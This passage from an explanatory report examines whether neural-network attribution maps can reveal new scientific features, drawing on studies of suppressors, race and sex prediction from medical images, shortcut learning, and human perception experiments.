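In the first example, the output is *s*, which is unrelated to *x*₂, so *x*₂ scores zero. It also scores zero in the example with the double weight. But the procedure is reliable only for linear models, and it describes a whole dataset rather than one input.

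The proposed definition of importance can miss relevant pixels when researchers apply it to each pixel separately. For example, an image might have two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label "same" if they match and "different" if they do not. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so neither would count as important, even though the two together determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover features that interact in this way. A similar problem arises in photographs when an object can appear in different places, because no fixed pixel then predicts the class. Researchers should therefore test the pattern that the map seems to point to, such as the brightness of the gap in a synapse, rather than the individual pixels with high scores.

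### True to the model or true to the data

Not everyone thinks a method should ignore suppressors. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right scores depend on what a person wants to know. They compare two versions of SHAP, which works out a feature's contribution by estimating what the model would output if only some features were known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that usually accompany the known ones.

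The difference shows up in a mortality model that Chen and colleagues built from a health survey of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. The interventional version gave BMI a score of zero. The observational version gave it a score well above zero, because BMI is correlated with features that the model did use. The second score is wrong as a description of what the model computes, but reasonable as a description of what goes along with a high risk of death.

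Chen and colleagues then tried both versions on two practical problems. In one, a model predicted whether people would default on a loan, and they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by interventional scores. An applicant who wants to change the model's decision needs to know which features the model uses, even if some of them have no real connection with repaying loans.

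The other problem resembled scientific discovery. The researchers measured the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model, which uses as few genes as it can, and ranked the genes by their average score. Both versions found the 40 genes more often than chance would, and the observational version found more of them. The sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, so scores that describe only the model miss some of the true causes.

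Chen and colleagues conclude that scientific discovery needs scores that are true to the data, while most other uses need scores that are true to the model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) disputes the claim about other uses, arguing that considering a model apart from the setting where people use it makes its effects on real populations harder to assess.

Observational scores don't solve the problem of suppressors. In the first example, *s* = 1 and *d* = 3. Suppose that across the whole dataset both follow a bell curve around zero, with a variance of 1 for *s* and 9 for *d*. The best guess of *s* from *x*₁ = 4 alone is 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. Adding *x*₂ raises the guess by 0.6 to the true value of 1, whereas *x*₂ alone leaves the guess at 0. The Shapley value averages these two changes and gives *x*₂ a score of 0.3, leaving 0.7 for *x*₁. The interventional scores would be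 −3 for *x*₂ and 4 for *x*₁, the same as DeepLIFT's. The observational score for the suppressor is closer to zero but still counts it as a contributor, as Wilming and colleagues also found in a more general analysis.

A discovery must be a fact about the data and about the world, so a map that is true to the model is not enough to establish one. But the map must still be true to the model when the claim is that a network has found something people missed. Otherwise the map may mark a feature the network never used, like BMI in the mortality model, and the network's success would be no evidence for that feature. The next step is to compare the marked feature with the labels, which rules out suppressors whichever attribution method suggested them.

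Suppressors can still be worth knowing about. An engineer needs to know that a wheat classifier depends on the grey paper, because the classifier may fail if someone changes the paper. A scientist who learns that the heartbeat contaminates a recording can build a better instrument.

### Race in X-rays

Comparing a feature with the labels does not rule out confounding, because a confounded feature does predict the labels in the data. Medical images contain many possible confounders. Clark and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat some lung conditions. A network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease, and anyone who measured the tubes would find a strong association with the diagnosis.

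Networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, a task that radiologists widely believe is almost impossible for a person. This is the best-studied case in which nobody knows exactly where the information comes from. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three archives of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, using patients' self-reported race.

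The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients, which is the probability that a random Black patient gets a higher score than a random patient of another race. Guessing would give 0.50. The watermark experiment used the same measure.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the archive used for training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different archive | 0.96–0.98 |
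| Chest X-rays with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| BMI alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Networks could also do this with images other than chest X-rays, reaching 0.81 on mammograms, 0.92 on neck X-rays, and 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from sources they had not trained on.

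The lower rows rule out some simple explanations. If the networks had only been estimating body build or recognising diseases more common in one group, body build or disease alone should have predicted race nearly as well as the images did. However, when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with equal rates of disease in each group, the AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may have contributed after all, or balancing the groups may have left too few images to learn from.

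Gichoya and colleagues also tested which kind of image detail carried the information about race. A low-pass filter blurs an image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail. Networks identified race from low-pass images until the blur was severe. They also did well on high-pass images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

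These experiments show that both coarse and fine detail contain information about race. They give only indirect evidence about which detail the original networks used when they had the whole image, because Gichoya and colleagues trained new networks on the filtered images, and each could learn whatever the filter had left.

No region stood out consistently across the attribution maps, which Gichoya and colleagues describe as "non-contributory". When they covered the regions that the maps marked, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so those regions were not the only source of information about race. In a more informative experiment, they divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to identify race almost as well as the whole image. Networks could also identify race from the lungs alone or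 from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the whole image.

The grid suggests that the maps had no clear focus because the information is spread over the whole image, as with the 101 cues, and not because the method was unfaithful.

### How the X-ray was taken

Gichoya and colleagues thought it unlikely that their networks relied on differences in how hospitals take X-rays. The networks worked on images from other hospitals, and networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment worked too. They added that in two of the archives, staff took all the images in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

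These checks rule out a quirk of one hospital or one machine, but not a difference that many hospitals share. Staff can use the same machine with different settings, and they often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which usually takes the picture from the front instead of the back. If patients of one race were X-rayed in bed more often at every hospital, a network could use this difference and still pass a test on images from other hospitals.

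The process may also have differed between patients. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) describes MIMIC-CXR, one of the two archives in question, as weighted towards emergency and intensive care. Portable machines took 60.5% of its 230,697 frontal images. Staff therefore took images in different ways within a single hospital, probably depending on how ill the patient was.

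Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take and process an X-ray influence a network's predictions of race. Correcting for these differences also reduced a known bias, in which diagnostic networks miss disease more often in some groups of patients. Part of what looked like a hidden feature of the body therefore came from the imaging. Networks could also be using anatomy, and their very high accuracy in predicting race is consistent with their using many sources at once.

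Whether such a setting counts as a confounder depends on the research question. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social construct, not a biological category. A difference in how staff X-ray patients of different races would confound a study of anatomy, but it may be a finding in a study of how hospitals treat those patients.

### Present in the model or used for the diagnosis?

A network trained to predict race shows that the information is in the images, but not that a network trained to diagnose pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models appear to use race, but they inferred this from their results and earlier reports of unequal performance, and did not test it. As its title indicates, the 2026 study of MIMIC-CXR examines the difference between what foundation models encode about a patient and what they use. Foundation models are large networks that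 developers train once and then adapt to many tasks.

Unequal performance across groups does not by itself show that a model relies on a misleading feature. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined how often a chest X-ray model wrongly reported no disease, and found that the rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. The model might have used signs of age as a shortcut, but one age group's diseases might also be harder to see, or the model might have had fewer good examples from one group to learn from.

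*Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that a diagnostic model may use race, sex or age only as a suppressor, to remove its effect from other, informative features, as with the blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. An attribution map would mark the attribute whether the model used it for this correction or as a shortcut to the diagnosis. To tell the two apart, a researcher could test the model on data in which the attribute no longer predicts the disease. A correction would still be useful there, so a fall in accuracy would point to a shortcut.

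### COVID-19, pneumonia and beer

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), a review of bias in medical AI, describes models for detecting COVID-19 and pneumonia. Researchers found that these models had succeeded by learning to recognise which institution an X-ray came from.

Suppose two hospitals each supply half of a set of X-rays, and 30% of the images from one show pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other. A program that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.76 on the combined images, but would do no better than chance within either hospital. Its attribution map might faithfully mark whatever reveals the hospital, and that feature would be associated with pneumonia in the data.

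DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, exposed the problem by testing networks on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The networks did much worse on these than on new images from the original sources, where they had done very well. The training data made this error easy to learn, because images with and without COVID-19 came from different collections. Attribution maps helped to narrow down the source by marking areas outside the lungs, including the letters that staff place on an X-ray to show left and right. Such a letter is easy to recognise once a map highlights it, whereas the signs of race in the previous case had no obvious location. The drop in accuracy was still stronger evidence of a shortcut than the maps, since a map can also highlight a conspicuous letter that the network ignores.

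Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, which nobody would expect an X-ray to reveal. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Since beer drinking leaves no known mark on the knee, the result showed that a respectable score can come entirely from indirect associations. They then linked the networks' ability to other variables in the images, and found that they could not simply remove the responsible features by preprocessing the images.

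Some of the indirect information may have come from real anatomy. Men and women differ in the size and shape of their knees and, on average, in how much beer they drink. A network could therefore predict beer drinking partly from a real property of the knee, but it would be wrong to call that property an effect of beer. If the label had been a disease with no well-understood connection to the knee, researchers might have mistaken the same AUC for a discovery.

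An association can also mislead when the disease causes the feature, rather than the reverse. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, give the example of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood that is linked to heart disease. Researchers long disputed whether high levels preceded the disease or resulted from it. Studies that followed people over time found that the levels rose first, which is evidence that they are not merely a result of the disease. But this does not show that the protein causes heart disease, because obesity, diet and inactivity can affect both. A feature that comes from the patient's body and predicts the disease everywhere may therefore still be the wrong thing to treat.

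### Equally accurate models that use different features

Even without confounders or suppressors, a faithful map describes only one model, and an equally accurate model may rely on other features. Chen and colleagues make this point about biological data, which many models may represent equally well.

Suppose two features always have the same value and both predict the label. The models in the next table then give the same output for every example in the data. The table shows DeepLIFT scores for an input where both features equal 1, with a reference of zero.

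| Model | Output | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Every row is faithful to its model. But a researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that *x*₂ did not matter, and one who saw only the last might think that *x*₂ counted against the class. No test on data from the same source could show which model was right, because the models always agree on that data. If the features no longer varied together in another hospital, some of the models would fail but not others.

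In the leukaemia experiment, the choice of model affected which genes the researchers found. Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes instead of choosing one from each group. With interventional scores, it recovered more of the 40 true genes than the sparse model did. Changing the model helped about as much as switching from interventional to observational scores. It took seconds, while one step in computing the observational scores took six hours on a laptop.

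Something similar could happen with the X-rays. Most of the nine squares were each enough to identify race, so one network could rely mainly on the shoulders and another on the area below the lungs, with the same accuracy. A researcher who saw only the first network's map might start looking for a racial difference in the shoulder.

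## How can one test whether people perceive a feature?

Researchers often support a claim of discovery by pointing out that experts did not know about the feature. This does not show that people cannot see it. Experts may never have looked at the feature, or they may see it without knowing that it is related to the label. For example, a biologist who cannot name the transmitter at a fly synapse may easily tell which of two synaptic gaps is brighter. To test whether people perceive a feature, researchers have to ask them about the feature itself. Testing whether people can use it to assign labels requires teaching it to them first.

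### Forced choice and sensitivity

In a two-alternative forced choice test, an observer sees two items, only one of which has the feature, and must say which one it is. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. If observers instead see one item and answer "Do you see it?", cautious people say no unless they are sure, so the score partly measures caution.

Psychologists convert the score into a measure of sensitivity called *d*′ ("d prime"). Suppose that each image gives the observer an impression of some quantity, such as the brightness of a gap, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around a different average for each class. Then *d*′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The observer compares two impressions, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as a single impression does, so

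*d*′ = √2 · *z*(proportion correct)

Here *z* turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. A score of 50% gives a *d*′ of 0. For 66%, *z* is 0.41 and *d*′ is about 0.58, so the two classes look different on average but overlap a lot.

This formula applies to tests that show two images. Many experiments instead show one image and ask the observer to choose between two labels. If the observer favours neither label, *d*′ is 2 · *z*, so a score of 66% corresponds to a *d*′ of 0.82.

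The score on pairs is directly comparable to a network's AUC, since both measure how often a random pair is ranked correctly. A network with an AUC of 0.97 for race on chest X-rays has a *d*′ of about 2.7.

People can score low even when they see the feature well. If the brightness of the gap overlaps so much between two transmitters that an exact measurement would sort only 66% of pairs correctly, a person who scores 66% sees the brightness as well as anyone could. Researchers should therefore compare people's scores with the score of a program that measures the same feature.

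### Why a score near chance proves little

Suppose an observer gets 52 out of 100 pairs right. It is tempting to report that the observer could not see the feature. But for a proportion *p* from *n* trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 trials, the interval is about ±10 percentage points, so the observer's true rate could be from 42% to 62%. The upper end corresponds to a *d*′ of 0.43, not far below the 0.58 in the earlier example. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 2,400 trials.

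Pooling many observers is a quick way to collect many trials, but the average can hide differences between people. If one person in ten sees the feature perfectly and the rest guess in a two-choice task, the average is 55%. Only the individual scores would show that some people see the feature clearly.

Failing to find a significant difference from chance is also not evidence that people perform at chance, because a small enough experiment will never find one. An equivalence test avoids this problem. Before collecting data, researchers choose a range of accuracies that they consider practically equal to 50%, such as 45% to 55%. They conclude that people are practically guessing only if the 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely inside that range. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) The range needs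 a lower limit because someone who reliably picks the wrong item must be perceiving a difference.

An observer who scores 51% on 100 trials has a 90% interval from 43% to 59%, so the result is neither significantly different from chance nor statistically equivalent to it. The same score on 2,400 trials gives an interval from 49.3% to 52.7%, which is narrow enough to pass the equivalence test. If observers are guessing, researchers need about 860 trials to have an 80% chance of passing that test.

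How wide the range should be depends on how people would use the feature. Even 55% accuracy on single synapses could be useful in the fly brain. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over a neuron's many synapses would be right far more often, as with the 101 cues.

### Changes that look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues did not test people on the patterns behind adversarial examples, but other researchers have. Their results suggest that intuition is a poor way to predict what affects human judgement.

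Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

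People might make more mistakes on the altered photographs simply because the changes make the pictures harder to see. The researchers used two controls to rule this out. In one, they flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its overall strength but almost completely removed its effect on networks. In the other, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog".

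In all three groups of images (pets, vegetables, and spiders or snakes), more than half of people's choices were for the class that the change favoured. When a correct answer was available, people also made more mistakes with the real changes than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found a 95% interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for this difference.

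The changes were visible. Elsayed and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 32 levels on a scale of 255, a size they chose so that people would notice. Veerabadran and colleagues add that such large changes may have covered parts of the picture that people needed. When they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made more mistakes with the real changes than with the flipped ones (13.5% compared with 8.9%), which fits that explanation. But it does not explain the aeroplane results, because covering part of an aeroplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

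Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people could guess a network's answer. In their first experiment, people saw abstract patterns that a network had confidently classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. Later experiments used other images and harder choices, and for most of them Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 91% of people did better than chance.

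Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure exaggerates the agreement. In the experiments with 48 labels, about 90% of people counted as agreeing with the network, yet nobody agreed with it on even half of the images. By the same measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement from the original data:

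| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight images to match to a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73% | 50% |
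| Objects with an altered surface, two labels | 60% | 50% |

People agree with the network more often than chance throughout, but how often depends heavily on the wrong answers offered. Dujmović and colleagues gave people four labels to choose from for each of ten of the abstract patterns. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious property with the pattern (an orange curve, for example, could be a volcano or a table lamp), agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. People had apparently been ruling out labels by colour and shape. The two items in a pair in a perception test should therefore differ only in the feature of interest, because otherwise people can score well by using something else.

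Dujmović and colleagues also produced their own static-like images, and people matched these to the network's labels no better than chance. One possible reason is that human eyesight cannot detect the features the network used. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, since that change is often too small to alter any pixel on a screen. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also make mistakes after changes to an object's colour or pose that anyone can see. They conclude that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore", which in this report's terms would be unnoticed rather than undetectable.

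Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels out of 255, and gave people unlimited time. Each trial showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, so people could not choose between them by their visible content. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, who each completed 104 trials. Eight of those trials had an obvious answer, to check that participants were paying attention.

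In the first of these experiments, people saw two versions of a cat picture, one altered to make a network more likely to classify it as a cat and the other less likely, and said which looked more like a cat. Sharpening or blurring could have influenced their choice, so the next experiment compared a change towards another class with a mirror image of the same change. The last experiment compared changes towards two different classes and asked, at different times, which version looked more like each class. People's choices depended on which class they were asked about, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture could not explain the results. A drawback is that the question could be odd, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

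In all three experiments, people tended to choose the version the networks favoured. On average, they did so about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the size of the change. With the smallest change in the last experiment, people chose as the networks predicted on 52% of trials (a *d*′ of about 0.07), compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to design the changes.

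An experiment with 100 trials could not have detected an effect of two percentage points. If Veerabadran and colleagues divided their trials evenly among the four sizes of change, they had more than 9,000 judgements for each. Their result is reliably above chance, but it would also pass an equivalence test with a range of 45% to 55%. People are slightly sensitive to the change, but not enough to use it to classify an individual picture.

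### Training

Nobody in these experiments was taught what to look for. An untrained person's failure to see a feature does not show whether the feature is undetectable or only unnoticed, since one would expect failure in either case.

Researchers can separate the two by testing people before and after training. For example, to find out whether people can use the brightness of the gap to tell two transmitters apart, they could give volunteers a first test and then divide them into two groups at random. Both groups practise on the same images and learn the right answer after each one, but the researchers tell only one group that the gap is important. Everyone then takes a second test with new images and no hints.

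If only the group that heard about the gap improves, the feature was unnoticed, and pointing it out was enough. If both groups improve equally, practice alone may have been enough, and people may be using some other cue. Researchers can check this by making all the gaps equally bright in some test images, where people who depend on the gap should fall back to chance. Without the second group, a rise from 50% to 66% could be credited to the attribution map that suggested the feature, even if people would have learned as much without it. The same design would suit studies like the one in which ophthalmologists trained to recognise a patient's sex from the retina.

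If neither group improves, and an equivalence test shows that both are close to guessing, the feature may be undetectable. But this conclusion only holds for the experiment's training and viewing conditions. Radiologists learn from thousands of images over several years, so failure after an hour of practice is weak evidence that people could never learn to see a feature. Zhou and Firestone found some improvement even within their short experiment with coloured static. However, all eight images stayed on the screen, so people may have done better towards the end by ruling out images they had already used. A feature that people cannot detect on an ordinary screen may also become visible once someone increases the contrast. In that case, people need a tool to see the feature, but not necessarily the network.

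### A feature of colon cancer

Pathologists judge how dangerous a tumour is partly by looking at thin slices of it under a microscope. Work on colon cancer provides one of the most complete examples of people learning a feature from a network and then testing it.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a network that predicts from such slides whether a patient will die of the disease within five years. They used 3,652 cases of stage II and III cancer, the middle stages. The AUC was 0.70 on a validation set of 1,239 cases and 0.69 on another of 738. This is modest, but adding the network's score to nine features that doctors already record improved predictions, so the score contained some information those features did not.

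To find out what that information was, Wulczyn and colleagues cut the slides into small patches and sorted them into clusters by appearance, rather than mapping pixel scores. A second network, trained to judge how similar images are, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and a standard program grouped patches with similar numbers. They then checked how well the amount of each kind of patch in a case predicted the first network's score. The clusters explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the scores, while known features such as the tumour's grade explained only 18%.

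The cluster most strongly linked to high-risk scores showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. It also predicted survival on its own. Unlike an attribution map, a cluster collects many examples of the same thing, so a person can look for what they have in common. Annotators recognised the feature, later named the tumour adipose feature, with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy, so people could perceive it.

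However, recognising selected patches is easier than scoring a whole tumour, and the same research had suggested both the feature and its link to survival. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature on patients from a different hospital. Two pathologists scored how widespread it was in slides from 258 patients, without using the network. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether it was widespread. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

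The pathologists' scores predicted survival. Among patients with the same stage of cancer, those with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it, with a wide 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.25. For patients in whom the feature was widespread, the figure was 1.87. The study does not show that the feature causes deaths, but people had learned to see it, and it helped predict survival in new patients. The evidence that the network used the feature is weaker, because it is a correlation with the network's scores, and nobody altered the fat in a slide and ran the network again to see whether its score changed.

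It is less clear that the feature was new. Human observers had already described contact between tumour cells and fat cells, and *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) relates the feature to this contact. Some experts had therefore noticed something very similar without the network, although it was not among the nine features that Wulczyn and colleagues took from standard records.

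People may also learn something slightly different from what the network found. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) used clusters to study the spread of colorectal cancer to the lymph nodes, and the strongest cluster contained inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells. The paper notes that this cluster resembles the earlier feature, but also that one cluster may include several kinds of tissue, so no exact definition may fit every patch. A pathologist who learns to recognise the typical patch may miss the others, in which case a test of perception covers only the part of the cluster that people have described.

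### Do attribution maps help people see?

Howard, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks*, trained a network to identify pacemakers and similar implants from chest X-rays. The network named the correct manufacturer for 99.6% of 225 images. Five cardiologists using a published flow chart scored between 62% and 89%, with a median of 72%. However, the flow chart was eight years old and did not include current devices.

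Howard and colleagues then show readers four X-rays of two pacemaker models and ask which ones match. The attribution maps in the next figure highlight a circuit board component that only one of the models has, and readers can use it to sort the four images. The component is a good example of an unnoticed feature. But the paper does not report a trial in which people learned from the maps and then identified new X-rays, and readers who return to the same four images have just seen the answer.

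Howard and colleagues put models that looked identical to them into the same class before training, so the study could not have revealed whether the network could tell apart models that the researchers could not.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 other studies of what people do with attribution maps, 47 of which compared people who saw maps with people who did not. Of these, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% found no effect in at least some conditions, and 29.8% found some harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report several outcomes. They do not reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

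The results depended mostly on the task. Maps often helped people notice that a network was relying on the wrong thing, but they seldom helped people, including medical experts, classify images. Maps sometimes made people more willing to accept a network's wrong answers, and in one study they led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

Even recognising what a network relies on can be difficult. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs with captions written on them. They varied how often the captions were wrong, then tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then judged from attribution maps which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each person gave six answers, so the 95%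 interval is roughly 46% to 58%, which rules out a large benefit from the maps but not a small one.

Studies of teaching provide the most encouraging results for discovery. Müller's review describes two in which people saw attribution maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart, and then classified images more accurately in a later test. Maps seem to help most when the distinguishing feature is easy to see but hard to find without guidance, as with the pacemaker component. In other experiments in the review, maps became less useful as the features that separated two classes grew more alike, because a map can show people where to look without making a faint difference easier to see.

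## What did attribution maps reveal about sex differences in the retina?

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but neural networks can. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, mainly to predict the risk of heart disease, and reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs. Their network was right 77% of the time even on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor in quality to assess.

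A quirk of one camera or one hospital probably does not explain this. Korot and colleagues trained their network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested it on patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera. Among patients with no disease at the centre of the retina, the network was right 85.4% of the time, close to its 86.5% on new UK Biobank photographs. As with race in X-rays, a difference that all hospitals share could still be responsible. Networks can also identify sex from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the layers of the retina in depth. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, describes a network with an AUC of 0.80 on photographs and 0.90 on full OCT scans. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) mentions a half-serious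 suggestion that networks were picking up traces of mascara or eyelashes. Make-up is a less likely explanation for the results on OCT scans, so at least some of the information probably comes from the eye itself.

### Which parts of the retina the maps marked

A retinal photograph shows only a few large structures. The optic disc is a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and blood vessels branch out from it across the retina. The macula is the area used for sharp central vision, and the fovea is the small pit at its centre.

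Several teams tried to find out which of these differences the networks relied on. Poplin and colleagues used soft attention, in which a network learns a weight for each region of the image. Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and recorded how the network's output changed. *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues, 2021) used a type of network that scores small patches separately, so its map comes directly from the calculation that produces the answer. *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology* (Ilanchezian, 2025) summarises the result.

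| Team | Method | Main regions |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | Soft attention | Optic disc (78% of maps), vessels (71%) |
| Dieck and colleagues | Grey squares | Optic disc (80% of maps), centre of the macula (about 50%) |
| Korot and colleagues | Attribution maps | Optic nerve, large vessels |
| Ilanchezian and colleagues | Patch-based network | Optic disc (evidence for "male"), macula (evidence for "female") |

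The optic disc appears in every row, but the teams disagree about the rest. Korot and colleagues also suspected that their network used the fovea, because the network's accuracy fell to 69.4% in eyes with foveal disease. However, such disease can also alter other parts of the eye, and the network had learned mostly from healthy people, so the drop may have another cause.

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Poplin and colleagues computed their maps from smaller, less powerful networks than the ones that reached 0.97, so the maps cannot show what the better networks used. Different networks may also rely on different regions if several regions each contain enough information, as in the X-rays from which networks predicted race. The agreement on the optic disc is weak evidence, because the disc, the vessels and the macula are most of the visible features in the photograph.

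After attribution maps had highlighted regions of the retina, Dieck and colleagues still had to do much more work to identify a feature that differed between the sexes. They found no structural difference at the centre of the macula. They then drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of the boxes overlapped heavily between the sexes. They finally noticed a difference in the angles between the main blood vessels after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently and correctly.

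Their image processing also limited what they could find. They evened out the colours before training, which made the vessels stand out but reduced any colour difference between men and women. Yamashita and colleagues, who had measured retinal anatomy directly, had found such differences around the optic disc.

Dieck and colleagues tested one explanation without using an attribution map. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a pattern in the light-sensitive cells. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from this group as female, so the team rejected the hypothesis.

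### Fourteen hypotheses from one network

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used attribution maps only to generate hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs. Their method has four phases: developing a network, forming hypotheses from images of how it works, testing these on a small set of photographs, and testing those that pass on a larger set.

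In the first phase, Delavari and colleagues trained a VGG16 network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, taken from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. The AUC was 0.658 on new photographs from the public collection and 0.728 on new ones from the hospital. A network trained on shuffled labels scored 0.480 and 0.422. Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97, probably because they had about 540 times as many training photographs as the 3,306 used here. The maps of this network may therefore not explain how the most accurate networks predict sex.

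Some of the lower score may reflect differences in age rather than sex. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, an earlier preprint of the study, gives the patients' ages, and the women in the public collection's test set were on average 3.2 years older than the men. Predicting sex from age alone could therefore give an AUC of about 0.58, and Poplin and colleagues' networks could estimate age from retinal images to within about three years. However, age cannot explain the features found later, because the men and women in the later sets were of similar age.

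In the second phase, the researchers made Guided Grad-CAM maps, which marked the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea in both sexes. Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's last layer. An edge detector would also mark vessels and the rim of the disc. Maps from the network trained on shuffled labels would have made a good comparison, but Delavari and colleagues used that network only as a benchmark for accuracy.

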